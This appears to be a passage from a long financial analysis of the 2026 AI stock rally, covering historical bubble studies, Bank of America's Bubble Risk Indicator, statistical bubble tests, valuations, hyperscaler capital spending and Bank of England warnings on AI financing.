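The chipmaker Micron rose 87.8% in May, and SK Hynix, another chipmaker, rose 78.6%. Each made up less than 1% of the world index at the start of the month, but together they accounted for 17% of its gain. A rally can therefore be narrow even if its leaders are not among the largest companies, and a study of concentration would miss this. Lamont still declined to call the rally a bubble. He thought the moves could reflect a lasting change in the companies' value, as in 2020, or speculation, as in 1999.

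### How often steep rises end in a crash

The most useful academic study starts from rallies rather than crashes, which avoids the problem with Goldman's list. The economist Eugene Fama has argued that nobody can reliably identify bubbles in advance. To test this, Greenwood and colleagues searched US data from 1926 to 2014 for industries that had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They called it a crash if the industry then fell 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

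They found 40 such run-ups, and 21 of them crashed. For comparison, the probability of a crash for any industry in any two-year period was 14%. Larger gains were more dangerous:

| Minimum two-year gain, both in total and relative to the market | Number of run-ups | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

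The results abroad were similar. Of 107 run-ups of at least 100% in foreign sectors, 53 crashed.

Fama was right about average returns, however. The 40 industries gained an average of 7% over the next year and nothing over two years, roughly the same as the whole market. Over the two years, the industries that crashed lost 42% on average, and the others gained 46%. An investor who sold every industry that had doubled would have avoided some crashes but missed about as many large gains.

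Even an investor who knew which run-ups would crash would have struggled to time the peak. Those 21 industries rose another 30% on average and peaked about six months after they first met the test. Computer hardware met it in March 1999 and then gained 113% over 17 months. Four others had already peaked when they met it.

The study also compared the run-ups that crashed with those that did not. Before a crash, volatility had usually risen over the previous year, and an average of 34% of the industry's companies had issued shares, compared with 22% in the run-ups that did not crash. Prices had also risen faster in the second year than in the first, newer companies had done better than older ones, and the whole market was more expensive relative to its profits. Heavy trading and fast sales growth did not distinguish the two groups.

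Greenwood and colleagues did not test the effect of breadth. In the typical run-up, 61% of the companies in the industry had doubled in price, so most of these rallies were broad within the industry. But all 40 were narrow relative to the whole market, because an industry that beats the market by 100 percentage points has outperformed nearly all others. In that sense, the study gives some support to Bank of America's warning. The whole market also did poorly afterwards, with an average return of 2% over the next year and 0% over two years.

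These odds are hard to apply to the Nasdaq 100 in October 2026 because the index is not an industry and was nowhere near 100 percentage points ahead of the market. It had gained more than 80% between its low of April 2025 and late May 2026, but the rest of the market had also risen. Chipmakers were much more likely to meet that threshold. The 53% figure is better read as a warning about the fastest-rising part of the index than as the probability that the whole index will crash.

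### Why narrowness might matter

The simplest reason to worry about a narrow rally is that fewer companies have to disappoint for the index to fall. Ten companies make up about half of QQQ, an average of about 5% each, so a 20% fall in a stock with that weight would lower the fund by about one percentage point. The same fall would lower an equal-weighted index of 100 companies by 0.2 points.

If some of the leaders of 2026 disappointed, others probably would too. The largest cloud companies planned to spend about $670 billion that year, much of it on AI. Their spending is income for Nvidia, Micron and other suppliers, whose sales would fall if the cloud companies cut back. Goldman said a downturn in AI investment was one event that could bring the leaders down.

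Crowding makes such a fall worse. When many funds own the same shares and some bought them with borrowed money, a drop forces the borrowers to sell, which pushes prices down further. Awesome Capital reported that hedge funds' borrowing and their bets on momentum were both near five-year highs in May 2026, and many investors described the market as "one big trade".

However, the winners' profits may justify their gains. If profits concentrate in a few companies, those companies' share of the market's value should grow too, and Lamont gave this as one of the two main reasons for the rise in concentration up to 2024. In May 2026 the ten largest companies earned 34% of the S&P 500's profits and made up 41% of its value, according to *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Profits could therefore explain much of these companies' weight in the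 index, but not all of it.

According to Financial Advisor, Kostin wrote during an earlier narrow rally that such markets usually led to large falls once investors lost confidence in a few expensive leaders. He considered that rally an exception because profits were growing across many companies. By that standard 2026 looks worse. Earnings per share at companies building AI infrastructure had risen 59% since January 2025, while those of the rest of the S&P 500 had risen just 1%, according to Goldman figures in the Miami Herald. The leaders' profits were real, but if they stopped growing, there was little profit growth elsewhere to support the index.

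### Too few bubbles to learn from

All of this evidence comes from a small number of events. The 21 US crashes in Greenwood and colleagues' study fall into about eight separate periods when grouped by date. Four of the run-ups began in 1928–29 and five in 1999–2000. The researchers adjusted their statistics for run-ups that began in the same year and acknowledged that the episodes were not independent.

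The sample of whole markets is even smaller. It has four bubbles (1929, the Nifty Fifty, Japan and the dot-com boom), and all four were narrow only if we are generous about Japan. Even if just 47% of bubbles were narrow, four in a row would be narrow about 5% of the time. The 80% in the example at the start could therefore be much too high. The 25% for ordinary rallies is even more uncertain, because people write far fewer histories of narrow rallies that didn't end in a crash.

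## How does Bank of America measure bubble risk?

The October warning was about breadth, but breadth has no known part in the Bubble Risk Indicator (BRI), the score that the derivatives team uses to rank markets. The BRI runs from 0, meaning no bubble-like price action, to 1, meaning an extreme amount of it. The team calculates it from prices alone, so it can score a single share, a sector, a national market or a commodity, and has ranked oil alongside South Korean shares.

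### The four inputs

The fullest public definition comes from the team's June note, which Økonomisk Ugebrev quoted at length. The BRI combines an asset's returns, volatility, momentum and "fragility". The team borrowed the idea from statistics, where four numbers called moments describe a data set's average, spread, lopsidedness and how often extreme values occur.

Returns and volatility have standard definitions. The return is the percentage change in price over some period. Realized volatility measures the size of the daily moves, which analysts scale up to a year:

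realized volatility = standard deviation of daily returns × √252

A year has about 252 trading days, so a share whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% has an annualized volatility of about 16%. A daily standard deviation of 3% gives about 48%.

Momentum usually means the return over the past six or twelve months, which would overlap substantially with the first input. Fragility is the least clear input because the bank has not published a definition. According to Wallstreetcn's *Bank of America Derivatives Team Warns* (2026), Bowler calculated in August that the number of "fragility events" among technology shares was on course to match the previous year's record. The context was sudden large moves in individual shares, so the input probably measures something similar.

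Bank of America has not published the periods over which it measures the inputs, the weight it gives each one, or how it converts them into a score between 0 and 1. The conversion affects what a score of 0.8 means. The June note described scores above that level as the top quintile, or top fifth. If the score were a percentile ranking an asset against its own past, a typical asset would score above 0.8 a fifth of the time, so a high reading would not be unusual.

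High scores seem to be rarer than that. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) reported in *避险不再安全，仿佛回到1999年* (2026) that only about 15 companies in the S&P 500, or 3%, were above 0.8 on October 23. The "top fifth" therefore probably means the top fifth of the scale, not of past readings.

### What a score above 0.8 means

The team says the near-term risk of a large move rises in both directions once a score passes 0.8. Higher volatility alone would have this effect. Suppose an asset's monthly returns follow a bell curve with an average of zero. If their standard deviation is 5%, a gain of more than 10% in a month has a probability of about 2%, as does a loss of more than 10%. If the standard deviation rises to 8%, each probability is almost 11%.

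In late October, Bank of America described a high bubble risk score as a reason for caution, not for leaving the market. In its historical data, the risk of a near-term fall increased after readings above 0.8, but the potential for gains was about as large. The bank therefore preferred to add protection rather than sell.

The claim is plausible but modest. Volatility tends to persist, so large moves often follow large moves. Because volatility is one of the four inputs, high scores would probably come before large moves even if the other three inputs added nothing. A fair test would compare the BRI's forecasts with forecasts from volatility alone, but the public accounts contain no such comparison. They also omit how many times assets have passed 0.8 and how many of those assets then crashed.

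The June note said that past bubbles had high scores as they formed and peaked. This leaves out how often assets scored high without being in a bubble, and the claim that bubbles are narrow has a similar gap.

### The team's view from July 2025 to October 2026

Share prices usually become less volatile as they rise, since markets tend to climb slowly and fall quickly. Bowler's team had long looked for cases where volatility rose with prices. In July 2025 it compared the US market with nine bubbles of the past century, from the Dow Jones in 1929 to the ARK Innovation fund in 2021. Volatility had risen as each bubble developed.

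Volatility wasn't rising with share prices in July 2025. Morningstar reported that the S&P 500's one-month volatility had just fallen to 8.5%, the lowest of the year, which corresponds to daily moves of about half a percent. The largest technology shares had climbed with rising volatility in early 2024, but Nvidia and Apple were now rising steadily. The strategists concluded that a bubble was not imminent but didn't rule one out, because the late 1990s had also had periods of low volatility. They saw some froth in newly listed companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

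By October 2025 the team was telling clients that an AI bubble still had room to inflate. A November 10 note said that low correlation between shares was holding down index volatility, according to Structured Retail Products (2025), a trade publication. When some shares jump while others drop, their moves partly cancel out, which complicates any reading of bubble risk for an index.

The effect can be large. For an index of *n* equally weighted shares, each with volatility σ and an average correlation of ρ with the others:

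index volatility = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

An index of 100 shares, each with a volatility of 40%, has a volatility of about 25% if the correlation between them is 0.4, but only 13% if it is 0.1. An index can therefore have a low bubble score even when many of its shares are very volatile.

BofA Securities' *10 Key Macro Views Shaping 2026* (2025), published in December, called the BRI "new", so the indicator had only about a year of live use by October 2026. Under the heading "No AI bubble yet", the paper reported that the BRI showed no bubble-like instability in core US technology shares. The BRI's results for 1929 or 2000 come from applying it to past data, and its designers already knew which of those episodes had ended badly.

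But another of the bank's measures, the Bull & Bear Indicator from Hartnett's team, rose from 7.9 to 8.5 that same month and triggered a sell signal, Edwards (2025) reported in *The bulls are too bullish*. The indicator draws on a survey of more than 200 fund managers. The two results can both be right, because investors may become very optimistic before prices start to move wildly.

The first high readings of 2026 were outside US technology. In February a fund of Brazilian shares scored about 0.8 after gaining nearly 30% since September, according to Structured Retail Products (2026). The strategists compared the fund with gold, silver and South Korea's Kospi index.

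In April, prices and volatility in the Nasdaq 100 rose together, a pattern that had been missing the previous summer. Goyder (2026), in *'Bubble' Signal Flagged by BofA as Tech Stocks, Volatility Soar*, reported that the strategists considered this rare except in recoveries from crises. That exception weakens the April signal, because technology shares were rising after geopolitical tensions had eased, and relief could explain some of the pattern.

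The case was stronger by late June, when the Nasdaq 100's score reached about 0.8. Accounts of the BRI often use only the name "Nasdaq", but the June note was about the Nasdaq 100. The score had risen even though the correlation between the index's members was historically low. Eight of the ten large US companies with the highest scores had a greater weight in the Nasdaq 100 than in the S&P 500.

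Health care moved into first place among S&P 500 sectors in August, with its highest bubble-risk score since September 2020. According to Al Bayan, US technology had taken first place in the ranking of 32 by October 6, with health care still near the top.

### The reversal by October 23

The ranking looked quite different 17 days later:

| Asset | BRI on October 23, 2026 |
|---|---|
| US health care | about 0.8 |
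| US consumer staples | about 0.74 |
| US energy | about 0.7 |
| US technology | about 0.5 |
| Nasdaq | about 0.3 |
| Seven largest technology companies | about 0.25 |

Consumer staples are everyday goods such as food, drink and toothpaste. Investors usually buy shares in staples and health care companies for safety, and money had moved into both as the AI trade faltered. Health care had the highest score of any asset in the bank's comparison.

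Some parts of the technology industry still scored well above the sector's 0.5. The bank's basket of US cybersecurity shares scored 0.92 and its software basket 0.76, Bu reported. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, had one of the highest scores in the S&P 500.

A Bank of America chart of sector scores over 30 years showed high readings for nearly all sectors in the late 1990s and again after 2020. The bank concluded that any sector can behave like a bubble when the whole market does, even if the companies' profits give no reason for it. It did not take the high scores for defensive shares as a sign that the bubble had passed.

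The bank treated a high score for chipmakers in June as evidence of an AI bubble, and a high score for toothpaste and medicine makers in October as evidence that bubble-like behaviour had spread. It may be right, but this interpretation makes the theory very hard to disprove. A simpler explanation of the October score is that nervous investors rushed to buy safe shares, which would also produce strong returns and momentum. The BRI is based only on prices, so it cannot distinguish a rush for safety from speculation.

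The chart is also hard to reconcile with the October 6 note's claim that bubbles stay narrow until they burst. If almost every sector was bubble-like in the late 1990s, the boom was in one sense broad. The team also wrote in July 2025 that history pointed to much stronger returns across the wider market in a bubble's final stages. These views are consistent only if bubbles can spread to many sectors while including few companies in each.

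The bank's company counts give this some support. At the height of the dot-com boom, 50 to 100 S&P 500 companies scored above 0.8. They were at most a fifth of the companies in the index but made up 20% to 40% of its value. On October 23, roughly 15 companies scored above 0.8, including Coca-Cola and the vaccine maker Moderna, and they made up only 2.2% of the index's value.

Size explains part of the difference. The companies with high scores in the dot-com boom each made up about 0.4% of the S&P 500, twice the average for an index of 500 companies. The 15 with high scores in October 2026 each made up about 0.15%. A collapse in all 15 would barely move the index, whereas the dot-com group was large enough to drag down the whole market.

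The bank used these figures to argue that the bubble was still localised. However, it compared the peak of one boom with a week when the other had already suffered a setback. A fair comparison would use a count from June, when Micron, AMD and Intel were near the top of the list, or from October 6, but the press accounts include neither count.

### A low score after a fall

The Nasdaq's score fell from about 0.8 in June to about 0.3 in late October. The score is based partly on returns and momentum, so it should drop once prices stop rising, whatever the reason. The fall is therefore not necessarily good news for investors who feared a bubble.

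An invented version of the indicator shows how. It ranks each input from 0 to 1 and takes the average, which may not be what the bank does:

| Input | During a steep climb | After a sharp fall |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Momentum | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Volatility | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Fragility | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **Average score** | **0.80** | **0.50** |

The asset in the second column has become more volatile and more fragile, and its owners have just lost money, but its score has fallen from 0.80 to 0.50.

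A low score can therefore mean that a bubble has not started, is in a quiet phase, or has begun to burst. The Nasdaq scored low in December 2025, before its big gains, and again in October 2026, after the AI trade had faltered. The score alone does not distinguish these two situations, so an investor also needs to know its recent path, and a price chart provides much of the same information.

The same problem affects the use of the BRI to find the "next" bubble. A ranking based on recent price behaviour will tend to put whatever investors have just been buying at the top. Health care led the S&P 500 sectors in August, technology then moved ahead, and health care led all the tracked assets in late October. Two changes of leader in under three months are hard to reconcile with the usual idea that bubbles build over years, but they would make sense if the BRI measures short-term instability.

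The indicator's early record is mixed. The Nasdaq 100 was setting records in early October, so no lasting fall had followed the June reading of about 0.8. But in late July, all six of the index's "Magnificent Seven" stocks whose companies reported results moved more than option prices had implied, which had not happened since the release of ChatGPT, Wallstreetcn reported.

The October reading was a better predictor, since technology shares went from first place to clearly losing momentum within weeks. But the team had warned of large moves both up and down, so a surge would also have counted as a success. For that reason, and because there are only two readings for US technology, it is too early to say whether the BRI works.

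### The Phillips-Shi-Yu test

Academics have published methods that anyone can rerun and criticise. The most widely used comes from the economists Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu. It looks for explosive prices, meaning prices that rise faster the higher they get. Its basic equation is:

Δy_t = α + β·y_{t−1} + Σ ψ_j·Δy_{t−j} + ε_t

Here *y* is a measure such as the ratio of share prices to dividends, and Δy is its latest change. The sum allows for the influence of recent changes, and ε is random noise. The important number is β, which measures how the level of *y* affects its next change. If β is zero, the level has no effect and prices wander at random. If β is negative, high prices tend to fall back. If β is clearly above zero, high prices lead to even faster rises.

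Researchers estimate the equation over many overlapping periods, which lets them date the start and end of each explosive episode. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls this the method's main advantage because it replaces stories told in hindsight. The paper warns that profits can also grow explosively when a technology is young, which may justify explosive prices.

*Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, applied a version of this test to US shares and gold. Both had become explosive in late 2025, the first time in at least 50 years that they had done so together. High test values had typically come before periods of weak or negative returns. But the test does not show when a bubble will burst, so investors who stayed in could still have made money.

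The result is less worrying if the test often mistakes technological change for speculation. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which a new technology raises dividend growth for a while and nobody speculates. A test that works properly should raise a false alarm in 5% of such simulations. The Phillips-Shi-Yu test did so in 93% of them when they applied it to share prices with the trend removed, and in 100% when they applied it to the price-dividend ratio.

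Share prices reflect dividends expected far into the future. So as a technology spreads, investors add its expected gains to prices ahead of time, and prices accelerate just as they would in a bubble.

To correct for this, the researchers estimated how much of the rise in prices could be explained by productivity, investment in information technology and patents, then tested the remainder for a bubble. For the dot-com boom, the ordinary test had signalled a bubble briefly in May 1996 and again from November 1999. The corrected test signalled one only from December 1999 to March 2000, the month of the peak. For the AI rally of 2020–2025, the corrected test signalled no bubble in the index, but it still signalled bubbles in Tesla and Apple.

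This is evidence against a simple "AI bubble" story, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness. High share prices can encourage companies to invest in technology, and the correction then removes part of the bubble as if it were genuine progress. Finding a bubble is therefore more convincing than finding none. Their data also end in 2025, so they don't cover the steep gains of spring 2026.

Changes in volatility can also cause false alarms, because the earlier tests assume that the typical size of price moves stays the same, which is untrue of AI shares. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) developed a version that allows volatility to change. They found that an older method had labelled too many AI companies as bubbles, but their test still found strong signals for Alphabet and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in the current cycle. It also dated explosive episodes in Tesla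 to June 2020–March 2021 and in Nvidia to January–August 2024.

Bank of America's BRI treats rising volatility as part of the evidence for a bubble, whereas Sarkar and Wells adjust for volatility so that turbulence alone doesn't look like one. A share whose price became much more volatile without accelerating upwards could therefore raise the BRI without changing the result of their test.

An explosive episode can end without disaster for shareholders. Nvidia's share price reached about $147 in November 2024, three months after the date the researchers gave for the collapse.

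### The log-periodic power law model

The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleague Anders Johansen developed a more ambitious method, which estimates when a bubble will end. They compared markets before a crash with physical systems that are about to change state, as water does when it boils. Their log-periodic power law model describes the logarithm of the price as:

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) − φ)

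The symbol t_c is the critical time, when the bubble should end, and A is the logarithm of the price at that point. The B term describes the accelerating rise, and the C term adds waves that come faster as the end approaches. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025), which builds on this model, interprets the waves as alternating phases of optimism and doubt among investors.

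This example shows the acceleration without the waves. If B is −0.1, m is 0.5 and time is measured in months, the price gains about 10.5% between 16 and 9 months before the critical time. It gains another 10.5% over the next five months, another 10.5% over the next three, and another 10.5% in the final month.

The model estimates when a bubble will end, which Bowler's team said nobody could know, but its precision is misleading. It has seven adjustable numbers, and quite different end dates can fit the same price history about equally well. The critical time is also only the theoretical end of the acceleration, after which prices could crash or simply rise more slowly. Refitting the model each week as new prices arrive is a useful check. If the estimated end date keeps moving further into the future, an investor has learned little more than that prices are still rising.

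## Did profits justify the prices of AI shares?

An investor has to look at profits, not just breadth and price patterns, to tell whether shares cost too much. A share can double because investors have lost their judgement or because the company's profits have doubled, and the price chart may look the same either way.

### What a high price assumes

The usual measure is the price-earnings ratio (P/E), which is a company's share price divided by its annual profit per share. If a share costs $100 and the company earns $2.50 per share a year, the P/E is 40. Analysts often prefer the forward P/E, which uses the profit they expect over the next 12 months.

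A P/E of 40 can be fair if profits grow fast enough. Suppose a share costs $100 and profit per share rises 30% a year for five years, from $2.50 to $9.28. If investors then pay a more ordinary 20 times profits, the share will cost about $186, a gain of 13% a year. If profits grow only 10% a year, the price will drop to about $81, and the buyer will lose about a fifth of the money. To earn 10% a year, the buyer would need profits to grow about 26% a year.

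A low forward P/E can also mislead, because it depends on profit forecasts. If a share trades at 20 times the profits analysts expect, and profits turn out half that large, buyers paid 40 times profits.

### The case that the prices were fair

Nvidia's results are the best evidence that profits had kept up. On November 17, the company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Its net income rose from $31.9 billion to $65.3 billion, so even if its share price had doubled over the same year, the shares would have been no more expensive relative to profits. Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That would be a quarterly rise of 12%, down from 20% in the quarter just ended.

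Nvidia's largest customers were also selling more. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) reported that revenue grew 48% at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and more than doubled at Google Cloud. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy much of this computing power to run their AI models, also grew quickly. OpenAI put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, up from $6 billion for 2024. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $14 billion in February 2026. People were paying for AI, but both companies still spent more than they took in, so their growth supports the suppliers' sales better than their own valuations.

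Technology share prices were also much lower relative to profits than during the dot-com boom. On October 20, technology companies in the S&P 500 traded at 19.8 times forecast profits, according to MarketWatch's *Investors' search for safety has made toothpaste stocks more expensive than tech* (2026), compared with roughly 50 times in early 2000. Consumer staples companies, which usually grow slowly, traded at 23.8 times forecast profits.

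Technology shares had fallen 3.8% in October by then, and staples had risen nearly 9%. Reversing those moves, with forecasts unchanged, gives ratios of about 20.6 for technology and 21.8 for staples at the end of September. Technology was therefore probably no more expensive than staples even before the sell-off, though forecasts change from week to week.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Walmart and Costco, at about 42 and 48 times forecast profits, pull up the staples figure, so the finding partly reflects how expensive those two retailers' shares had become. The technology figure also leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which the S&P 500 places in other sectors.

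Interest rates make the contrast with 2000 less reassuring, though they don't remove it. A P/E of 19.8 means investors get about $5.05 of expected annual profit for every $100 they pay. At October 5 yields, $100 of ten-year US government bonds paid about $5.31 a year with far less risk, so buyers of technology shares were still relying on growth. They relied on it much more in early 2000, when a P/E of 50 gave them $2 and the bonds paid more than $6.

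Profit forecasts for the S&P 500 as a whole were rising faster than share prices. The index's forward P/E, the ratio of its price to forecast profits, fell from 22.18 at the start of 2026 to 20.77 in June, investingLive reported. The index rose about 9% over the same period, so forecast profits must have risen about 16%. Analysts usually lower their estimates during a quarter, but by September they had raised them for two quarters in a row, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026), and they then raised them again in a third. In early November the index's forward P/E was the lowest in more than three years.

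FactSet also found at about that time that the Magnificent Seven were reporting slower profit growth than the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Nvidia had not yet published its results, so the seven's final figures may have been better. Still, investors had been paying extra for these companies' faster growth. In May, the ten largest companies earned 34% of the index's profits and made up 41% of its value, so investors were paying about 35% more for each dollar of their profits than for a dollar earned by the rest.

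### Who defended the prices?

Some of the most confident defenders run the companies themselves. In late October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity". He predicted that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in revenue within five to ten years, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Jassy knows Amazon's order book better than any outsider, but he also has an interest in defending its spending.

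Morningstar's analysts, who have less at stake, rated the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker Applied Materials as significantly undervalued in late November, though share prices had fallen by then.

In December 2025, Jean Boivin, head of the BlackRock Investment Institute, saw less reason to worry about a bubble while so many people were talking about one. A record 54% of investors in a Bank of America survey in October 2025 thought AI shares were in a bubble. But many people also warned of a bubble in the late 1990s, and share prices still collapsed.

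Savita Subramanian of Bank of America is sometimes quoted as a defender of AI share prices, but that describes only her earlier position. In *Bank of America predicts an ‘air pocket,’ not an AI bubble*, Rogelberg (2025) quotes her as saying in December 2025, "Are we in a bubble? No." Compared with 2000, profits were growing, new share listings were smaller, and investors were speculating less in companies without profits. But she expected an "air pocket", a drop while investors waited for the spending to pay off.

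Even then she did not think shares were cheap. Two months earlier, the S&P 500 had been expensive on all 20 of her team's valuation measures, and on nine of them it was more expensive than in the dot-com boom (Lichtenberg, 2025, *The S&P 500 is close to market peak*). Six of her ten signals of a market peak were present. By June 2026 seven were present, about as many as at past peaks. Expensive shares had been beating cheap ones by a wide margin, which she linked to speculation. SpaceX's stock market debut had also weakened her point about small listings.

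In June, Subramanian forecast a decline but not a collapse. Her year-end target for the S&P 500 was 7,100, about 4.5% below the index's level at the time. By October 6, the index was about 10% above that target.

### Spending more than the business brings in

The case against the prices starts with capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. Four companies spent more than $210 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The quarter's total equalled 84% of their spending in all of 2024.

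| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **$210.2 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

Fitzgerald, who compiled most of these figures, expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. AI accounts for most of the growth in spending, though some of the money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

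The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Fitzgerald calculated that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capex, fell from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion in a year. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone, partly because of a European fine and the cost of building up a stock of chips to sell.

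Their profits fell much less than their cash because of an accounting rule. When a company buys a server, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, rather than subtracting the full price from its profits at once. The yearly charge is called depreciation. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers over six years and the cost of data centres over seven to 40.

Chipmakers report their profit on a sale at once, while their customers spread the cost over several years. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips and records the cost over six years, at $10 billion a year. If the chipmaker keeps two-thirds of its revenue as operating profit, as Nvidia did in the third quarter, it reports $40 billion. The two companies' combined profits rise by $30 billion that year, even if nobody has yet paid to use the chips. If the cloud company orders nothing the next year, the chipmaker no longer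 earns that $40 billion, but the cloud company still records a $10 billion cost.

The main weakness in the argument from low P/Es is that a building boom had raised the profits of 2026. Technology shares were not expensive relative to those profits, but chipmakers often look cheapest when their industry is at its peak, because profits are high and investors expect them to fall. A P/E of 19.8 is good evidence that the market was not repeating the bubble of 2000, but much weaker evidence that the shares were cheap.

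### When suppliers finance their customers

Some of the customers' money also comes from the suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. That computing power runs on Nvidia's chips, so part of the money can return to both investors as revenue.

Even if Anthropic received the full $15 billion and spent all of it on this contract, it would still need the other $15 billion from customers, other investors or lenders. Circular deals can bring sales forward and make demand look stronger than it is, but they could not by themselves produce $115.8 billion of revenue in a quarter.

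The greater danger is that the losses would come at the same time. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Microsoft could lose both a customer and part of its investment, and Nvidia might get fewer orders from Microsoft. Something similar happened after 2000 to telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel, which had lent customers the money to buy their equipment. When those customers failed, the manufacturers lost the loans as well as the orders.

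Data-centre construction involves similar links. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that a single company can finance a data centre, buy its services and supply its equipment, which makes it hard to see who would bear a loss. Subramanian had compared AI funding to a Gordian knot in October 2025, though she regarded the tangle as a complication rather than a risk in itself.

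### The Bank of England's warning

The AI companies were also borrowing much more than analysts had expected. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, four times their recent annual average. Bank of America's Yuri Seliger expected roughly another $100 billion in 2026. (Fortune printed "million", evidently by mistake.) The Bank of England later estimated that the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) would issue more than $305 billion of bonds that year. The Bank of England's group includes SpaceX, so the totals are not quite comparable, but borrowing clearly far exceeded the forecast.

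The $305 billion is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The figure excludes chipmakers and specialist data centre operators. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports a broader count of about $450 billion in AI debt issued in 2026 up to the start of October. Its title quotes Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who warned of possible market shocks from AI five days before Bank of America's note.

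The Bank of England issued its formal warning on November 26 in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concluded that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. The report also said that AI investment was supporting world growth and that the UK financial system was resilient.

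The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. This total includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, and it is not a loss, as Faisal (2026) explained in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. Unlike repaying an old debt, honouring a purchase commitment gets a company something useful for its money, but the company may have to keep buying after its own customers have stopped.

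Some of these commitments don't appear on the companies' balance sheets. Separate legal entities borrow the money and build the data centres, while a hyperscaler promises to lease them or guarantees the debt. Meta's reported debt, for example, leaves out much of what it owes. The company owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

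The Bank of England's job is to assess what would happen to banks, lenders and pension funds if share prices fell, so its 2026 report did not judge whether AI shares were overpriced. The report said that uncertainty over how much AI investment would turn into earnings had made prices more volatile. The Bank had come closer to a judgement in December 2025, when its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) described US share valuations as near their most stretched since the dot-com boom.

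It also suggested that AI companies' demand for money might be pushing up interest rates around the world. If so, the boom may have narrowed the stock market rally both by raising AI share prices and by making credit more expensive for homebuilders and other companies outside AI.

### How much profit, for whom and how soon?

Both sides accept that AI companies were selling a great deal and spending even more, but they disagree about future profits. According to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), Bailey said in November that two of the risks were that markets might overvalue the returns and that the profits might arrive late.

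In December 2025 Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, argued that $8 trillion of capital spending would require about $800 billion of profit a year "just to pay for the interest", and that companies would have to replace the equipment within five years. Those figures imply an interest rate of 10%, which is more than Alphabet or Microsoft pays on its bonds but is a reasonable return for shareholders to demand on a risky investment.

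A similar calculation for 2026 gives a less alarming result. If the companies divide their planned capex of $730 billion, the middle of the range, as Alphabet divided its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure, 65% will go to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. Depreciation would be about $92 billion a year if the servers last six years and the data centres 20 on average. A 10% return would add $73 billion, so the companies would need roughly $165 billion a year from this investment after electricity, staff and other running costs. Spending a trillion dollars in 2027 would raise the requirement by about $225 billion.

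Alphabet's share of the 2026 total is about $45 billion a year. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from about $15 billion in the third quarter of 2025, adding at least $60 billion at an annual rate. Running costs use up part of that, and Alphabet plans to spend significantly more in 2027. But with growth on this scale, the spending could pay for itself, which Krishna thought impossible. However, if the chips are worth replacing after three years instead of six, the requirement for 2026 rises from $165 billion to about $245 billion.

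Even if AI is very profitable, the profits may not go to the companies in the Nasdaq 100. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs, which gives its customers a strong reason to look for cheaper chips. Google already sells its own chips. A fund such as QQQ, which owns both Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, might not suffer much if Alphabet gained what Nvidia lost, but it would suffer if competition passed the gains to the businesses and households that use AI. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, add to that competition because they can be cheaper to run than the leading companies' models.

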